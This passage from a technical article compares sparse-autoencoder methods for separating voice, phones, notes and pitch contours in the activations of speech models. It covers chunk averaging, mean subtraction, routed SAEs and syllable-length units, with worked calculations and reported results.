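A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both, using only part of the dictionary for the neighbour. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so no information can leak from one to the other through attention.

In a random sample of Mean-Chunk latents, 34.8 per cent represented a recognisable concept that did not depend on particular words, compared with 17.2 per cent for a BatchTopK SAE. Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two passages shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for a Temporal SAE.

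Averaging works only if the important properties survive in the mean of the span. In audio, whether they do depends on how many phones the span contains. In the earlier example, the voice made up 4 per cent of a frame's squared length. Its share of an average over *n* phones is 4/(4 + 96/*n*), which gives the following values for phones of four frames.

| Chunk at 50 Hz | Duration | Phones | Voice's share of the average |
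|---|---|---|---|
| 32 frames | 0.64 s | 8 | 25% |
| 128 frames | 2.6 s | 32 | 57% |
| 512 frames | 10.2 s | 128 | 84% |

The chunk lengths in *Beyond Token Scale* thus cover very different mixtures of information when counted in frames. The shortest chunk still mainly describes a few phones, while the longest mainly describes the voice and the recording conditions. The SAEs that Mariotte and colleagues trained on singing and those that Wang and colleagues trained on codec averages are at the long end of this range.

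Cross-Chunk looks especially promising for always-present attributes. Two neighbouring chunks of speech contain different phones but the same voice, microphone and room, so these are most of what can be predicted about one chunk from the other. Pairing chunks by one speaker in two different rooms could also separate the voice from the acoustics, since the chunks would share only the voice. Pairing chunks by two speakers in one room could isolate the acoustics in the same way. Nobody appears to have tried either.

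### Separating the constant part first

A simpler route leaves the SAE as it is and changes its input. One averages each recording, fits one dictionary to the averages, and fits another to what remains in each frame. Der and colleagues tested this on conversation turns under the name "decoupled SAE":

$$\hat{x}_t = f_{\text{constant}}(\bar{x}) + f_{\text{frame}}(x_t - \bar{x}).$$

In the earlier example, coding a voice densely along ten directions took 5,000 activations over ten seconds of audio. The decoupled version needs ten activations for the whole recording.

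In the text experiment, the split reduced accuracy somewhat. With 64 active latents in each dictionary, the relative error per token was 0.212, compared with 0.162 for a single per-token SAE with 128. This comparison puts the split at a disadvantage because it counts the 64 turn-level latents again at every token, although they never change within a turn. Der and colleagues also tried a single SAE in which half of the latents had to reconstruct the average by themselves, and its error per token was 0.167.

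They also raise a more basic objection, which is that researchers cannot use the two dictionaries to trace how a voice influences the way a model represents phones. If a researcher removes a latent from the constant dictionary, every frame shifts by the same vector. Subtracting the new average cancels that shift, so the frame dictionary's output does not change.

Subtracting the average also alters properties that are not constant. Suppose a property has strength *a* in a fraction *q* of a recording's frames and is absent from the rest. Its average strength is then *qa*, so subtraction leaves (1 − *q*)*a* in the frames with the property and −*qa* in the frames without it.

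| Property | Share of the recording | Left when present | Left when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| [s] | 5% | 0.95*a* | −0.05*a* |
| Chord | 50% | 0.5*a* | −0.5*a* |
| Drone | 100% | 0 | – |

Subtracting the clip's average barely affects a phone, but a chord that fills half of the clip loses half of its strength, and the frames without it gain an opposite signal of the same size. Since latents cannot be negative, the second dictionary may need another latent for "not this chord". Similarly, if two people in a conversation speak for equal amounts of time, subtracting the average leaves half of the difference between their voices in each person's frames.

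One could instead split each frame using a speaker subspace, with one dictionary for the component inside the subspace and another for the rest. Each frame is split separately, so this method can follow a change of speaker. But it also removes from the second dictionary's input any content that lies in the speaker subspace.

Either way, the differences in how speakers pronounce each phone stay in the frames, so the second dictionary could still contain latents that merge a phone with a voice. The first dictionary has far fewer examples to learn from. Parra's training frames, for instance, come from about 4,600 recordings, hardly more than the 4,096 latents in the dictionary.

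The closest audio experiment uses labels instead of averaging. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (Guta, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the latents of a TopK SAE into a linguistic group and a paralinguistic group, which covers voice, emotion and prosody (pitch and loudness). In one version, the linguistic group has 4,096 latents, of which 240 are active per frame, and the paralinguistic group has 1,024, of which 16 are active. The SAE is trained so that classifiers can recognise phones from the linguistic group and speakers from the paralinguistic group. It is also trained to make opposing classifiers fail at recognising speakers from the linguistic group and phones from the paralinguistic group.

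The researchers then trained new classifiers to check the result. For WavLM-Large and 251 audiobook readers, they found the following.

| Latents used | Phone error | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, all latents | 6.8% | 100% |
| Linguistic group | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Voice, emotion and prosody group | 94.8% | 99.6% |

Sixteen active latents per frame are therefore enough to identify these speakers, at least when the classifier can use a whole utterance. The separation raised the reconstruction error from 0.043 to 0.113, and it was weaker on podcasts, where the classifier could still identify the speaker from the linguistic group in 19 per cent of cases. When Guta and colleagues instead subtracted a predicted speaker offset, following *Eta-WavLM*, accuracy on the audiobook readers fell only from 97.4 to 95.4 per cent.

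Sparsity alone did not produce the separation. When the researchers left out the opposing classifiers on SPEAR, another speech encoder, 99.8 per cent of speakers could be identified from the linguistic group. The method also does not separate properties by time scale, since pitch, which changes within a syllable, is in the same group as the voice, which does not change at all. It needs labels for every property it separates, so it cannot reveal an attribute that nobody has labelled.

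### Audio models with their own split

Some audio models already divide sound into segments of varying duration, which changes what an SAE receives. *Entropy-based Coarse and Compressed Semantic Speech Representation Learning* (2025) merges HuBERT units at 50 Hz into groups of variable length. A language model predicts each unit from the ones before it. Comparing the model's uncertainty about the next unit with a threshold determines where each group ends. The groups therefore depend on how predictable the speech is and need not coincide with syllables.

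If such units did last about a syllable each, eight seconds of speech at five syllables per second would give 40 vectors instead of 400. A long vowel would count as much in the SAE's loss as a short one, and an SAE limited to 50 activations per vector would use 250 per second of speech instead of 2,500. A voice would still be repeated in all 40 vectors, with a duty cycle of 100 per cent. About three phones would share each vector, and their durations would be lost unless the model stored the length of each unit separately.

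A separate voice code addresses the other half of the problem, attributes that are always present. The speech generator IndexTTS2, for example, takes the voice from a separate recording. If a model passed the voice along as a single vector, one could analyse that vector with its own dictionary and use the frames to study everything else. One would need to test whether the frames still contained the voice, since later layers could copy it into every frame.

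A dedicated voice branch doesn't have to be constant over time either. *FineSpeaker* (2026) computes a speaker vector for every frame and joins it to content features from Whisper. It notes that speaker features at this resolution can still be sensitive to what the person is saying. To counter this, it takes the content features from the first half of a recording and the speaker features from the second. The two halves have the same voice but different words, which is also why Cross-Chunk should favour voices. They normally share a microphone and a room as well, so a "speaker" code trained this way may also encode those.

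### A phone, a note, a pitch contour and a voice

The table compares how each route would probably handle four kinds of event at 50 Hz. Its entries are based on the calculations above, not audio experiments, except for those on voices in the mean subtraction row.

| Route | Phone, 80 ms | Note, 500 ms | Pitch contour, 1–2 s | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE, frames 20 ms apart | May enter the reserved group | Reserved group | Reserved group, since pitch changes little in 20 ms | Reserved group, together with shorter events |
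| Temporal SAE, frames 300 ms apart | Other latents | Divided between the groups | Mostly other latents | Reserved group, mixed with room and microphone |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | New at the onset, then predictable | Same as the phone | Partly new in every frame | Predictable, but without a sparse description |
| Persistent SAE | Smeared unless the decay is short | Suits a decay of about 0.8 | Delayed | Builds up slowly from zero |
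| Averages over several seconds | Lost | Lost unless it recurs often | Average pitch kept, shape lost | Kept, mixed with room and microphone |
| Mean subtraction, two dictionaries | Kept | Weakened if it fills much of the clip | Kept, relative to the speaker's average | Constant part separate, the rest still in the frames |
| Syllable-length units | Merged with its neighbours | Depends on how units form in music | Roughly one value per syllable | Repeated in every unit |
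| Separate voice code | Kept | Kept | May end up on either side | Separate if the code is constant |

The pitch contour is the hardest case because it lasts over a second but keeps changing. Methods that reward constancy treat its movement as noise. A Persistent SAE could follow it, but during a steady rise its state lags by γ/(1 − γ) frames, which is 80 milliseconds for γ = 0.8 and about a second for γ = 0.98. An average over the contour cannot distinguish a rise from a fall with the same mean, unless the model already represents "rising" in single frames.

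Mean subtraction can also express pitch relative to the speaker, an advantage unrelated to sparsity. A pitch of 180 Hz is high for some speakers and low for others. If a model represents pitch along a direction that adds to the rest of the activation, subtracting the recording's mean leaves the deviation from that speaker's usual pitch, which is closer to what listeners hear as intonation. One could then train a Temporal SAE on the remainder, with a comparison distance of 200 or 300 milliseconds and contrasting frames drawn from the same recording. The two methods would complement each other, since the subtraction handles the voice and the agreement term handles notes and phrases.

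To compare the routes fairly, researchers would need events of known duration. Smoothness, which several of the text studies report, is a poor criterion. Luo and colleagues found that the states of their slow latents were very smooth, but the activations behind them were less smooth than those of ordinary SAEs, so the smoothness came from the averaging. A better test would be to add known vectors to the activations of real recordings, some for 80 milliseconds, some for 500 and some throughout, and check whether each method recovers their directions and their start and end times. The vectors should also vary in strength and depend partly on the phone, as real voices do.
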